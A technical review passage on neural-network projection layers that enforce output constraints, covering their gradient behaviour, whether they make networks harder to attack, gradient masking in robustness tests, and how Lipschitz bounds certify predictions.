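Schneider and Kuhn compared several layers on two tasks. In the first, a network divides money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each, and is scored by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the variability of returns. In the second, a network distributes a ride-sharing fleet over 150 zones, with at most 10% in each, and is scored by the share of demand served. One of the layers, RAYEN, moves forbidden outputs in a straight line towards a fixed interior point until they reach the boundary of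 the allowed region.

| Layer | Sharpe ratio | Demand served |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-point projection | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| DC3 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| HardNet | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| RAYEN | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Soft-radial projection | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Nearest-point projection did worst on the second task, which Schneider and Kuhn attribute to lost gradients. That explanation is plausible, but RAYEN also loses part of the gradient and matched the best score. The number of directions lost may matter more than whether any are lost. When the network's output is outside the permitted set, RAYEN removes only the gradient along its line, whereas nearest-point projection can remove the gradient along many directions at once.

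Schneider and Kuhn's own layer avoids the loss by never quite reaching the boundary. It starts from an interior anchor point u₀ and finds q, the point where the line from u₀ to the raw output u leaves the permitted set. (If u is already permitted, q is u itself.) The layer then returns

u₀ + r · (q − u₀)

where the fraction r rises towards 1 as u moves away from the anchor. Different raw outputs always give different results, and the Jacobian is invertible wherever it exists.

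However, the gradient becomes small far outside the set. Suppose the boundary is at distance 1 from the anchor and r = 0.1 + 0.9ρ/(ρ + 1), where ρ is the squared distance of u from the anchor. The layer multiplies the part of the gradient along the line by 0.144 at distance 2, but by only 0.0018 at distance 10. The layer also moves outputs that were already permitted, and it isn't 1-Lipschitz in general. For example, with the same r and a ball of radius 2 as the permitted set, it stretches small changes along the line by about 11% at distance 1.73.

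Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks*, keep the nearest-point projection but replace its Jacobian during backpropagation with

I − ddᵀ

where d is the unit vector from the projected output to the raw one. This surrogate removes only the part of the gradient along the displacement, however many constraints are active. For a small enough training step, it leads to the same projected output as the exact gradient, but its effects can build up over many steps. In Rashwan and colleagues' tests, it was faster and more stable than the exact gradient.

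In the box example, the surrogate gradient is about (−0.05, −0.12). Training moves against the gradient, so the second output rises from −0.2 until it enters the box and can approach its true value of 0.3. After that, d points along the first output alone, and the surrogate sets that output's gradient to zero, so the first output stays at 1 although its true value is 0.6. Rashwan and colleagues' network, ProjNet, has further trainable layers after the projection, which can move the output into the interior.

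### Penalising the displacement

ENFORCE counters drift by adding the squared projection displacement to the loss:

‖P(ŷ) − y\*‖² + λ_D ‖ŷ − P(ŷ)‖²

Here y\* is the true output and λ_D sets the strength of the penalty. With both terms halved, as in the reactor example, the backbone receives

Πg + λ_D (ŷ − P(ŷ))

The second term restores a gradient in the directions where Π removes it. For an affine constraint, the gradients of the two terms with respect to the raw output are perpendicular, so neither cancels any part of the other.

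When λ_D is 1, the constraint is affine and the true output obeys it, the two squared distances add up to ‖ŷ − y\*‖², the plain network's loss, by Pythagoras's theorem. Training then proceeds exactly as it would without the layer, and the projection matters only afterwards. In the reactor, the gradient is (−1, 1, 1) + (0.1, 0.2, −0.1) = (−0.9, 1.2, 0.9), the same as the plain network's. A λ_D below 1 gives more weight to errors along the constraint set, and a λ_D above 1 gives more weight to errors perpendicular to it.

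Lastrucci and Schweidtmann varied λ_D in the fitting test with y₁ = 2 sin 5x, where the constraint is curved and this equivalence is only approximate. The penalty halved the number of projection steps needed after training, without adding computation during training. They explain that without the penalty, the backbone can learn a function far from the true one, as long as its projected outputs are correct. ENFORCE was more accurate than the plain network at every weight they tried, but λ_D = 2 gave noticeably poorer results than a well-chosen weight. Their main results for this test use λ_D = 0.5.

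The evidence is weaker for ENFORCE's activation rule, which skips the projection during training when its first step would increase the error. The backbone then receives the full gradient, as a plain network would. In an early version of the paper, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann write that this rule speeds up training and improves results, but their comparison is with a fully unconstrained network. They do not report results for ENFORCE with the rule switched off. In the fitting test, the projection was active from the first few iterations, so the rule may have had little effect.

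Rashwan and colleagues use the same kind of penalty to speed up their projection algorithm, but it made some of their results worse:

| Penalty weight | Linear programs (share of optimum) | Radio transmission (average capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 3.01 |
| 0.01 | 99.1% | 2.82 |
| 1 | 96.3% | 1.79 |

On the radio task, the largest penalty weight lowered the score to that of a version without the projection. On two sets of quadratic problems, the penalty made little difference. It hurt performance on linear programs, probably because their best solutions usually lie at corners. Without the penalty, a region of raw outputs projects exactly to the right corner, so an imprecise backbone can still reach it. The penalty pulls the raw output towards the corner, where a small error is more likely to move it out of that region.

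A displacement penalty also can't bring an output into the interior by itself. In the box example, it pulls (1.5, −0.2) towards (1, 0), but the pull shrinks to zero at the boundary. With small training steps, the raw output approaches the corner without entering the box, and the prediction stays at (1, 0). Updates from other examples may move the raw output into the box, where the ordinary gradient returns.

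The same limitation appears in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error to choose actions and a projection can replace unsafe actions with safe ones. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends a displacement term large enough to restore a useful gradient but small relative to the main loss. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), such a penalty moved the network's choices to the boundary of the safe set, but not to the best safe action inside it. Adding a different term moved them into the interior.

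### Curvature and ill-conditioned constraints

With a curved constraint, the layer can also enlarge gradients. If the constraint is the unit circle, the layer multiplies the sideways part of a gradient by the same factor as it multiplies a small sideways change in the raw output. For one AdaNP step, that factor is 50.5 when the raw output is 0.1 from the centre, but only about 0.5 when it is 10 away. A few examples with raw outputs near the centre could therefore dominate a training update.

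AdaNP backpropagates through each of its steps, so it has to store the matrices from all of them. By Lastrucci and Schweidtmann's formula, a batch of 200 examples with 200 outputs and 150 constraints needs about 56 megabytes per step, or 5.6 gigabytes for 100 steps. Πnet avoids this storage by differentiating only the end point, but Grontas and colleagues note that the matrix in the resulting linear system may have no inverse, so they use a heuristic solution. The bound ‖Πg‖ ≤ ‖g‖ applies to the exact derivative, and an approximate one could violate it.

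Both the forward and backward passes through an equation constraint use the inverse of BBᵀ. If two equations are nearly the same, BBᵀ is ill-conditioned: it has an eigenvalue close to zero, so its inverse has a very large one. For an affine constraint, Π still cannot lengthen a gradient in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors grow. In the earlier example of two streams carrying 1 and 1.01 units of heat, the eigenvalues of BBᵀ are about 4.02 and 0.000025, a ratio of about 160,000. This can turn single-precision rounding into errors of around 1%.

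For a curved constraint, a nearly singular JJᵀ can make the derivative of a step very large, even in exact arithmetic. The extra term in that derivative depends on how fast Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ changes, which can be very fast when JJᵀ is nearly singular, as it is near the centre of the circle.

ENFORCE includes eigenvalue clamping as a safeguard, particularly for its reformulated inequalities. Clamping raises every eigenvalue below a chosen floor to the floor value before inverting the matrix. This limits how large the inverse can become, but makes the correction less complete. With a floor of 0.001 in the heat example, each step removes about 2.5% of the violation associated with the small eigenvalue, so 8% would remain after 100 steps. For an affine constraint, the clamped step still cannot enlarge a gradient. In the direction associated with the small eigenvalue, it lets through most of the gradient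 component that an exact projection would delete.

Goertzen and colleagues' HardNet++ uses damping for a similar purpose, but it adds a constant to every eigenvalue. This also discourages long steps into regions where the linear approximation is poor. With their constant of 0.3, a damped step in the heat example leaves about 7% of the violation associated with the large eigenvalue, whereas a clamped step would remove all of that violation.

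## Does projecting the outputs make a network harder to attack?

Some constraints are the same for every input, such as the static actuator limits that Schneider and Kuhn give as an example. If such a constraint set is also convex, adding a projection layer to a backbone cannot raise the Lipschitz constant. This does not guarantee that the network becomes harder to attack, because the inequality Lip(P∘f) ≤ Lip(f) allows the two sides to be equal, and an attacker looks for the input changes whose effect on the output the layer reduces least.

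### How much sensitivity survives

Consider a backbone with a single input x and the raw output (100x, 0). Its gain, the length of the output change divided by the length of the input change, is 100. The gain after projection depends on the constraint:

| Constraint | Output change per unit of input | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| y₂ = 0 | (100, 0) | 100 |
| y₁ + y₂ = 0 | (50, −50) | 70.7 |
| y₁ = 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

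The composition rule gives a bound of 100 in every row. The constraint y₁ = 0 removes the sensitivity only by fixing the first output at zero for every input.

Even with many constraints, projection can reduce worst-case sensitivity much less than average sensitivity. If 200 outputs must satisfy 150 independent equations, projecting a change in a random direction keeps a quarter of its squared length on average, which halves the root-mean-square gain. But an attacker can choose an input direction whose effect survives the projection. Suppose the backbone also has 200 inputs, and the entries of its Jacobian are independent standard normal numbers. The largest singular value of a large random matrix of this kind is about the square root of its number of rows plus the square root of its number of columns, here 28.3. After projection, the Jacobian behaves like a random matrix with only 50 rows,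 and its largest singular value is about 21.2. The worst-case gain therefore falls by about a quarter. With 3,072 inputs, as in a small colour image, it falls by only about 10%.

The layer helps even less with a trained network, because the network's sensitivity isn't random. If the true outputs satisfy By = b for every input, with B and b fixed, then differentiating with respect to the input shows that B times the true Jacobian is zero. All of the true system's sensitivity therefore lies along the constraint set, where the layer preserves it. A backbone that has learned the system well will also have most of its sensitivity there.

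The inequality also compares one backbone with and without its layer, not two separately trained networks. Training through the layer doesn't stop the backbone from becoming highly sensitive in the directions the layer deletes, so a large measured reduction may consist of sensitivity that a plain network would never have developed. Training with the layer could even make the backbone more sensitive along the constraint set than a plain network's, and the inequality would still hold.

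### What the layer guarantees

A projection layer gives two guarantees that hold against any attacker. The first is a limit on the size of the error, which applies when the constraint set is bounded. In the reactor with feeds of 10 and 8, no outflow can be negative, so the permitted outputs run from (0, 10, 8), where nothing has reacted, to (8, 2, 0), where all the ethylene has reacted. These points are 13.9 apart, and no attack can cause a larger error, however sensitive the backbone is. The balance equations alone would not give a limit, because they describe an infinite line. The limit of 13.9 is still weak, because an attacker could switch the prediction from no reaction to a complete one.

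The second guarantee applies when the true output v belongs to the convex set that the layer uses. As the accuracy result for convex sets showed, projection then never increases the error, and this includes errors that an attacker causes. For any perturbation δ,

‖P(f(x + δ)) − v‖ ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − v‖

This holds for every δ, including one that an attacker chooses after studying the layer. So for a given backbone and attack budget, the worst error with the layer is no larger than the worst error without it. This result is more useful than the Lipschitz comparison because it is about the distance from the truth.

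How much the layer helps depends on the direction in which the attack moves the output. Suppose an attacker tampers with the reactor's temperature reading but not with the feed readings, and the true outflow is (6, 4, 2). If the attack moves the raw output to (7, 5, 3), the error is 1.73, and projection reduces it to 0.58. Moving the raw output to (7, 3, 1) produces the same initial error, but projection leaves this output unchanged because it already satisfies both balances. An attacker who knows the balances would aim for an output that satisfies them.

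The guarantee does not cover an attack on a feed reading, because the constraint set then moves away from the true outflow.

### When the output is a class

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one, so an attack succeeds if it changes which score is highest. A common constraint requires the scores to be non-negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. Projecting the scores to meet this constraint subtracts the same number from each one and replaces any negative results with zero. The highest score stays the highest, so the layer never changes the predicted class. An attack therefore succeeds against the whole network exactly when it succeeds against the backbone alone.

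Other constraints can make a classifier easier to fool. Suppose a network scores an image for "cat", "animal" and "vehicle", and a program reports either "cat" or "vehicle", whichever scores higher. A projection layer enforces the rule that the cat score cannot exceed the animal score. The image shows a cat, and its scores are (0.9, 0.9, 0.7). An attacker manages to lower only the animal score, to 0.3:

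| | Cat | Animal | Vehicle | Reported class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Cat |
| After the attack, without the layer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Cat |
| After the attack, with the layer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Vehicle |

The layer replaces the cat and animal scores with their average, so the attack on one score also lowers the other. Both guarantees hold. The attack changes the raw scores by 0.6 but the projected scores by only 0.42, and projection brings the attacked scores closer to the correct answer, (1, 1, 0). The reported class is still wrong because neither guarantee applies to the gap between two particular scores.

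### Broken rules as a warning

In the cat example, the attack produced an image that the backbone scored as a cat but not as an animal. A system that looked for such contradictions could have refused to answer. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, built a defence on this idea. They convert each logical rule into a number that measures how badly the scores break it. For "every cat is an animal", the number is

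cat score × (1 − animal score)

It is 0.09 for the original image and 0.63 after the attack. They add up these numbers over all the rules and reject any image whose total exceeds a threshold, which they set to reject about 10% of ordinary validation images. They also use the total as a penalty during training.

Their clearest results come from photographs of seven animal species, with rules that link the species to properties such as having stripes or laying eggs. They attacked several versions of a standard image classifier, with perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 0.5. One attacker had to build the attack on a substitute network and did not know the rules. The other knew both the network and the rules, and searched for a wrong answer that broke as few of them as possible. The accuracy was:

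| Classifier | No attack | Attacker with a substitute network | Attacker who knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.6% | 51.2% | 25.6% |
| Trained with the rules | 99.1% | 76.7% | 31.7% |
| Plain, with rejection | 92.7% | 88.9% | 39.3% |
| Trained with the rules, with rejection | 93.2% | 98.3% | 60.7% |

These figures count a rejected attack as a correct answer and a rejected ordinary image as a mistake, which is why the last classifier scores higher under the weaker attack than under no attack. Rejection still clearly helped. The rules also helped during training, though this may be partly because they supplied missing information. Only 30% of the training images had labels, and those images lacked 90% of their labels.

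The stronger attacker knew both the network and the rules, so either or both could have caused the drop from 98.3% to 60.7%. Another attack, which used the network's weights but ignored the rules, reduced the last classifier's accuracy to 66.6%. Access to the network may therefore have mattered more than knowledge of the rules.

The defence worked less well on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Training with the rules and rejecting contradictions raised accuracy from 48.4% to 60.2% against the weaker attacker, and from 29.0% to 37.6% against the stronger one. The rules for this dataset only link each class to a broader category, and Melacci and colleagues found that attacks often changed the class and category together. Later attacks do this deliberately. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes one that uses a graph of label relations to find which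 other labels must change along with the target to keep the false answer consistent.

A projection layer would defeat this kind of detector if the detector saw only the final output. The layer repairs every violation, so the output for an attacked image looks as consistent as any other. The detector that Melacci and colleagues propose relies on the network breaking rules more often on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and they expect this difference to be smaller with hard constraints than with a penalty.

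A designer can keep the warning by recording the projection displacement before discarding the raw output. In the cat example, the attack raises the displacement from zero to 0.42. The displacement is informative only if it is normally small, which training through the layer doesn't ensure. A displacement penalty like ENFORCE's should help. But an informed attacker could still look for a wrong answer with a small displacement, just as the stronger attacker above looked for wrong answers that broke few rules.

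### Making the layer fail

An attacker can also target the calculation inside the constraint layer of some networks. Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond NaN*, studied networks whose last layer solves an optimisation problem with the constraint Ay = b, where the earlier layers compute the matrix A from the input. If A is singular, meaning that its rows or columns are not independent enough for the calculation, the solver may return "NaN", the computer's code for an undefined number. The attacker tries to find an input that produces such a matrix.

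They tried three ways of doing this, all based on gradient descent:

- The first replaces one row or column of the current A with zeros and searches for an input that produces the result.
- The second aims for the singular matrix nearest to A.
- The third tries to increase A's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, until the solver fails.

The first method is the crudest, but it succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts in each of four settings. The second succeeded in at most 7% of attempts, because rounding errors left its target matrices slightly non-singular. The third method's success rate ranged from 0% to 85%.

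One of the settings was a simulated self-driving car that chooses its speed after seeing a traffic sign. The attacker could change the image of the sign but not the car's other readings or its physical limits. The attack still succeeded every time and left the car without a valid speed. This test was more generous to the attacker than most, since any valid image counted, however different from the original. (Wong and colleagues show that the altered image can also look much like the original.)

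Their defence computes the singular values of A and raises any that are too small, which keeps the condition number below a chosen limit. No attack succeeded with limits from 2 to 200. However, the layer then enforces a slightly different constraint from the one the network specified. For the two streams carrying 1 and 1.01 units of heat, the condition number is about 400, so a limit of 100 would change the balance equations. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann's eigenvalue clamping should give similar protection.

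Wong and colleagues point out that their attack does not work if the constraints are fixed. An ordinary sudoku always has the same rules, so the attacker cannot affect A. They used a variant in which the puzzle's regions change from one image to the next. Similarly, if a projection layer's B is fixed and has independent rows, the program can compute and check (BBᵀ)⁻¹ in advance, and no input can make the inversion fail. If B depends on the input, the designer needs to know that BBᵀ stays well away from singular for every input an attacker could supply.

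### Constraints on the input

Rules about inputs affect an attack more directly, by reducing the number of perturbations an attacker can use. In internet traffic, for example, the record of a connection that uses the UDP protocol cannot contain the flags of a different protocol, TCP, so a security system can discard any record that combines them. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned such rules from data on network intrusions and phishing. Their algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a genuine example breaks. Up to 82% of the inputs that standard attacks produced broke the remaining rules. Forcing the attacks to obey the rules raised the classifier's accuracy by up to 34%.

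Attackers can adapt to rules about inputs too. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, designed an attack that penalises broken rules during its search and recalculates any feature determined by other features. Against one network for credit scoring, it cut accuracy on the loan applications under attack from 68.3% to zero. On botnet traffic, where the features had to satisfy 360 linear constraints, two of the five networks lost no accuracy, even when the search ran ten times as long. Rules about inputs can therefore be a serious obstacle to attackers, but this depends on the data and the network.

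A designer might use such a rule against the heat-exchanger attacks by Roy and colleagues. The inputs include 100 readings of the heat flowing through a wall, which in the data always follow a sine curve that varies only in height. The attacks kept every reading within a normal range, but altering a few readings breaks the curve, so a check on its shape would probably catch such changes. It would not catch a change to the inlet velocity or temperature, and for three of the four networks, every successful attack on a single input changed one of those.

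An output projection layer leaves the attacker free to use any of these perturbations. It acts only after the backbone has responded to them.

### The closest thing to a direct test

Attack tests on projection layers are hard to find, and there may be none that compares the same backbone with and without a projection layer. Some recent work on physical models does involve attacks. For instance, Huang and colleagues use them during training to make a network less sensitive, but their method enforces the physics with penalties rather than projection.

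The nearest substitute is POD-DeepONet, one of the four networks that Roy and colleagues attacked. It can only produce combinations of 32 patterns, which a standard statistical method extracts from the training data, so its 15,908 outputs always lie in a fixed 32-dimensional flat set. The network predicts the weight of each pattern directly, so there is no raw output to project, but its possible outputs form the same kind of set that an affine projection layer would allow.

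The first two columns of figures below give the share of 310 test cases in which the attack changed the prediction by more than 30%. The last column gives the largest change Roy and colleagues observed.

| Network | One input altered | Up to ten inputs altered | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 29.6% | 37.0% |
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
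| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 100% | 62.8% |

POD-DeepONet was the easiest to attack through a single input but the hardest to attack through ten. Roy and colleagues attribute the second result to the 32 patterns, which they say limit the possible error, and they recommend similar output constraints as a defence.

That explanation is doubtful, because a flat set extends to infinity, so restricting the output to one doesn't limit the size of the error. MIMONet had no such restriction, and its largest change was only 1.3 percentage points higher. POD-DeepONet was also about a trillion times less sensitive to the 100 heat readings than to the inlet velocity and temperature, so an attacker gained almost nothing by altering the heat readings as well. This difference in sensitivity could explain the result even if the output constraint had no effect.

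These figures are also hard to interpret because Roy and colleagues measured how far each attack moved the prediction from its original value. All of that movement is error if a sensor reading is false, but not if the inlet velocity really has changed.

### When an attack fails for lack of a gradient

Any future test of a projection layer will have to account for gradient masking, in which an attack fails because it cannot find a useful gradient, even though a harmful perturbation exists. Most standard attacks use gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the best known, repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the damage fastest, and after each step it brings the perturbation back within the allowed size. If the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow.

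Projection onto a set defined by inequalities can hide a network's weakness from gradient-based attacks such as PGD. Suppose the raw output is 3 − 40x, the layer limits it to between 0 and 1, and the attacker can move x by up to 0.1 from zero. At x = 0 the raw output is 3 and the final output is 1. Small changes in x leave the final output at 1, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move from its starting point. A tester might conclude that the network is robust, but this is true only for changes of up to 0.05. At x = 0.075 the final output has fallen from 1 to 0.

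The layer does not cause this problem when all its constraints are equations, because it then multiplies the gradient by Π, which removes only directions that have no effect on the final output. If an attack through such a layer finds no gradient, either the output really is insensitive to small changes at that point or the cause is outside the layer, for example in the backbone.

Masking has misled researchers before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Brau and colleagues describe defences across the field that work against known attacks but then fail against stronger or better-tuned ones.

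For a projection layer, the simplest check is to ignore the layer when computing the gradient but include it when measuring the damage. In the example, the raw output has a slope of −40 everywhere, so PGD moves straight to x = 0.1 and finds the failure. This method can waste effort on directions that the layer removes, so testers should also run the ordinary attack. Random starting points also help. In the example, a quarter of them already produce a lower output, though with thousands of inputs the chance of starting at such a point could be tiny.

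Testers can also use differential evolution, a search that needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations and repeatedly combines and mutates the best. Roy and colleagues compared it with PGD. Against POD-DeepONet, the network with the output constraint, PGD succeeded in 0% to 6% of cases and differential evolution in 34%, so testing with PGD alone would have made the network look almost immune. But PGD did better against NOMAD when it could alter ten inputs, succeeding in 82% of cases compared with 66% for differential evolution, so a careful test needs both methods.

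How robust a network appears also depends on how much computation the attack uses. On the botnet data, Simonetto and colleagues' gradient attack left one network's accuracy at 96.1%, the same as without an attack, while a search reduced it to zero. Another network had 94.0% accuracy against the search with the standard number of steps. Doubling the steps reduced its accuracy to below 40%, and using ten times as many reduced it to zero.

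## How does a Lipschitz bound certify a prediction?

A Lipschitz bound can certify, without running any attack, that no perturbation up to a certain size will change a prediction. For a classifier, that size depends only on the margin between the two highest scores and an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. But for an ordinary network, the available upper bound is usually so large that the guarantee covers only tiny perturbations.

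### The margin certificate

Let F be the function that turns an input into a list of class scores, and let L be its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm. An input change δ changes the scores by some vector Δ, whose length is at most L‖δ‖₂. The gap between the scores of classes i and j changes by Δᵢ − Δⱼ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

|Δᵢ − Δⱼ| ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √2 L ‖δ‖₂

The factor √2 is the length of a vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The worst case is a change that lowers one score and raises the other by the same amount. The highest score therefore stays the highest as long as

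‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. It covers every other class as well as the runner-up, because the others have further to climb.

Suppose a network gives an image scores of 3.2 for "cat" and 1.8 for the next class, so the margin is 1.4. If L = 1, the certified radius is 0.99. A perturbation of length 0.9 could at worst lower the cat score to 2.56 and raise the other score to 2.44. If L = 100, the certified radius for the same scores is only 0.0099. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would not increase the radius, because it would also multiply L by 100.

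Luo and colleagues prove the general version for any ℓp norm:

‖δ‖ₚ < margin / (2^(1 − 1/p) · Lₚ)

Here Lₚ is the Lipschitz constant when the ℓp norm measures both the inputs and the scores. The factor is √2 for the ℓ2 norm and 2 for the ℓ∞ norm, because under the ℓ∞ norm one score can fall by L∞‖δ‖∞ while another rises by the same amount.

These results grew out of the layer-by-layer bounds of Szegedy's group. In 2017 Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko derived a guarantee from the gradients of score differences. Bounding the differences directly can give a larger radius than bounding all the scores together. For example, the scores 3x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ have a joint Lipschitz constant of √18, so the formula divides the margin by 6. But their difference is 2x₂, which has a constant of 2, so the true radius is half the margin, three times as large.

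In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues used the √2 formula in training. To aim for a radius c, they added √2·c·L to every score except the correct one, so the network had to score the correct class higher than the others by at least that much. With L = 1 and c = 1, the runner-up's score would rise from 1.8 to 3.21, and the cat image would count as an error during training.

For a network that predicts quantities, the definition of L guarantees that an input perturbation of size ε moves the output by at most Lε. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) prefer this form because it is not restricted to classification. If an engineer can tolerate an output change of t, the certified radius is t/L for every input and does not depend on a margin.

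### Stable, not correct

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, which does not make it correct. If the image with scores of 3.2 and 1.8 actually shows a fox, the network will still classify it as a cat throughout the certified radius. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true class at the time of the prediction.

An extreme case is a classifier that labels every image "cat". No perturbation can change its prediction, so its certified radius is infinite, but its accuracy is only 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified at a stated radius. This classifier would score 10% at every radius.

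Likewise, for a physical prediction, the Lipschitz bound guarantees only that tampering with a sensor adds at most Lε to the network's existing error.

A certified radius is only a lower limit on the size of the perturbation needed to change the prediction. If the radius is tiny, the network may be fragile, or it may be robust but the Lipschitz bound is too loose to show it.

### Why ordinary networks get tiny certificates

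Ordinary training does not limit the product of the layers' constants. With twenty layers that each have a constant of 1.5, the product is about 3,300, and a margin of 1.4 certifies a radius of about 0.0003. If each layer had a constant of 1.1, the product would be about 6.7 and the radius about 0.15.

The product often greatly overestimates the true Lipschitz constant. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite earlier experiments in which it was too large by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰. One cause is the misalignment between layers described earlier, and another is neurons that never switch on. Kuang and colleagues give the example of a network that computes y = ReLU(1000x) and then ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so the output is always zero and the true constant is 0.

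Many ordinary networks are fragile, so a tighter bound would not solve the whole problem. If a perturbation of length 0.1 changes a prediction, no valid certificate for that input can exceed 0.1. Brau and colleagues conclude that training has to move the decision boundary away from the data.

Training can lower the bound considerably on easy tasks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, ul Abdeen and colleagues report a bound of 140.6 for an ordinary network with 96.5% accuracy, and 9.8 for a network trained to keep the bound low, with 97.1% accuracy. With a margin of 1.4, these bounds would certify radii of 0.007 and 0.10, although the two networks' margins probably differ too. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, their method for larger networks still gave a bound of about 65,500. Certifying a radius of 0.1 with that bound would require a margin of about 9,300.

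### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

The product bound does not use the fact that the slope of ReLU, like that of several other common activation functions, always lies between 0 and 1. For example, a small network that computes ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) has two layers with constants √13 and √2, so the product is about 5.1. But if s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two ReLUs, the network's slope is 3s₁ − 2s₂, which must lie between −2 and 3, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 3.

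Fazlyab and colleagues automated this kind of reasoning in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), with a method called LipSDP. Suppose x changes by d, and the outputs of the two ReLUs change by e₁ and e₂. Because the slopes lie between 0 and 1, neither e₁(3d − e₁) nor e₂(2d − e₂) can be negative. LipSDP searches for non-negative weights on these expressions that prove a bound. In this case, weights of 2 and 3 work:

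(e₁ − e₂)² + 2e₁(3d − e₁) + 3e₂(2d − e₂) = 9d² − (3d − e₁ − e₂)² − e₂²

The left-hand side is at least the squared change in the output, (e₁ − e₂)². The right-hand side is at most 9d², so the output changes by at most 3|d|. For a larger network, the same argument requires a large matrix to have no positive eigenvalues. Finding the weights that give the smallest bound is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

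LipSDP can still overestimate the Lipschitz constant. The true constant of this small network is 1, because both ReLUs switch on at x = 0 and their slopes of 3 and 2 then partly cancel. LipSDP doesn't account for this because it ignores biases, the constants that each layer adds. Its bound must therefore also hold for networks with the same weights but different biases, such as ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 10), which has a slope of 3 between x = 0 and x = 5. Kuang and colleagues show that this kind of error can grow exponentially with depth.

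The larger difficulty is the amount of computation, because the matrix grows with the number of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues offered a version that uses one weight per layer instead of one per neuron, which is faster but gives looser bounds. They also split deep networks into blocks, bounded each block and multiplied the results. A third version, meant to be the most accurate, used weights that link pairs of neurons, but other researchers later found counterexamples to it. A newer method, ECLipsE, solves a small problem for each layer in turn, so its computation grows only in proportion to depth. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's.

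On one small MNIST network, Kuang and colleagues obtained a product bound of 26.78, while ECLipsE took nearly five minutes to find a tighter bound of 17.88, which would increase every certified radius by about half. With a simpler method, they lowered the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half of that reduction. The method searches for the best way to rescale the weights and biases without changing the network's output. For example, dividing the weights and bias that feed into a ReLU by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged but alters the layers' Lipschitz constants.

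### Bounds that hold near one input

Certifying a single image only requires bounding the network's sensitivity near that image. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, calculate layer by layer the range of values that can reach each neuron when the input stays within a ball of radius ε around the image. If the value entering a ReLU is always positive, its slope is exactly 1 throughout the ball, and if the value is always negative, the slope is 0 and the neuron has no effect. These narrower slope ranges go into a semidefinite program like LipSDP's.

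The certificate cannot extend beyond the ball. Suppose the constant is 1 within a distance of 0.5 from the cat image. The margin formula gives 0.99, but the certified radius is only 0.5, because the network might be much more sensitive further away. A larger ball might give a larger certified radius, but it might also have a larger constant, which reduces the value from the margin formula, so it makes sense to try several sizes.

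Xu and Sivaranjani tested this on an MNIST network that was trained to have small gradients and had a product bound of 236.4. On only 20 test images, the local bounds increased the average certified radius by a factor of 6.14. On a synthetic network with 30 layers, the product bound was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the centre of the ball had a length of 0.0015. The local bound came close to 0.0015 once the ball was small enough. This comparison exaggerates how loose the product is as a global bound, because the network may be far more sensitive elsewhere.

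Some methods only estimate the local constant. CLEVER, which Luo and colleagues review, samples gradients around the input and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the largest gradient norm nearby. The estimate is often accurate, but it doesn't certify the prediction, because the samples may miss a small region where the gradient is much larger.

### Why nobody computes the exact constant

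A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs where the same neurons are switched on, so its exact Lipschitz constant is the slope of the steepest region. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but exact methods exist for small networks. Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis developed one, LipMIP, and proved in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a close estimate.

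*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows a stronger result: for networks with three layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard. This is because it can be hard to tell whether a network's output ever changes. Even an approximation within a factor of a million would have to be zero exactly when the true constant is zero, so computing it would reveal whether the output ever changes.

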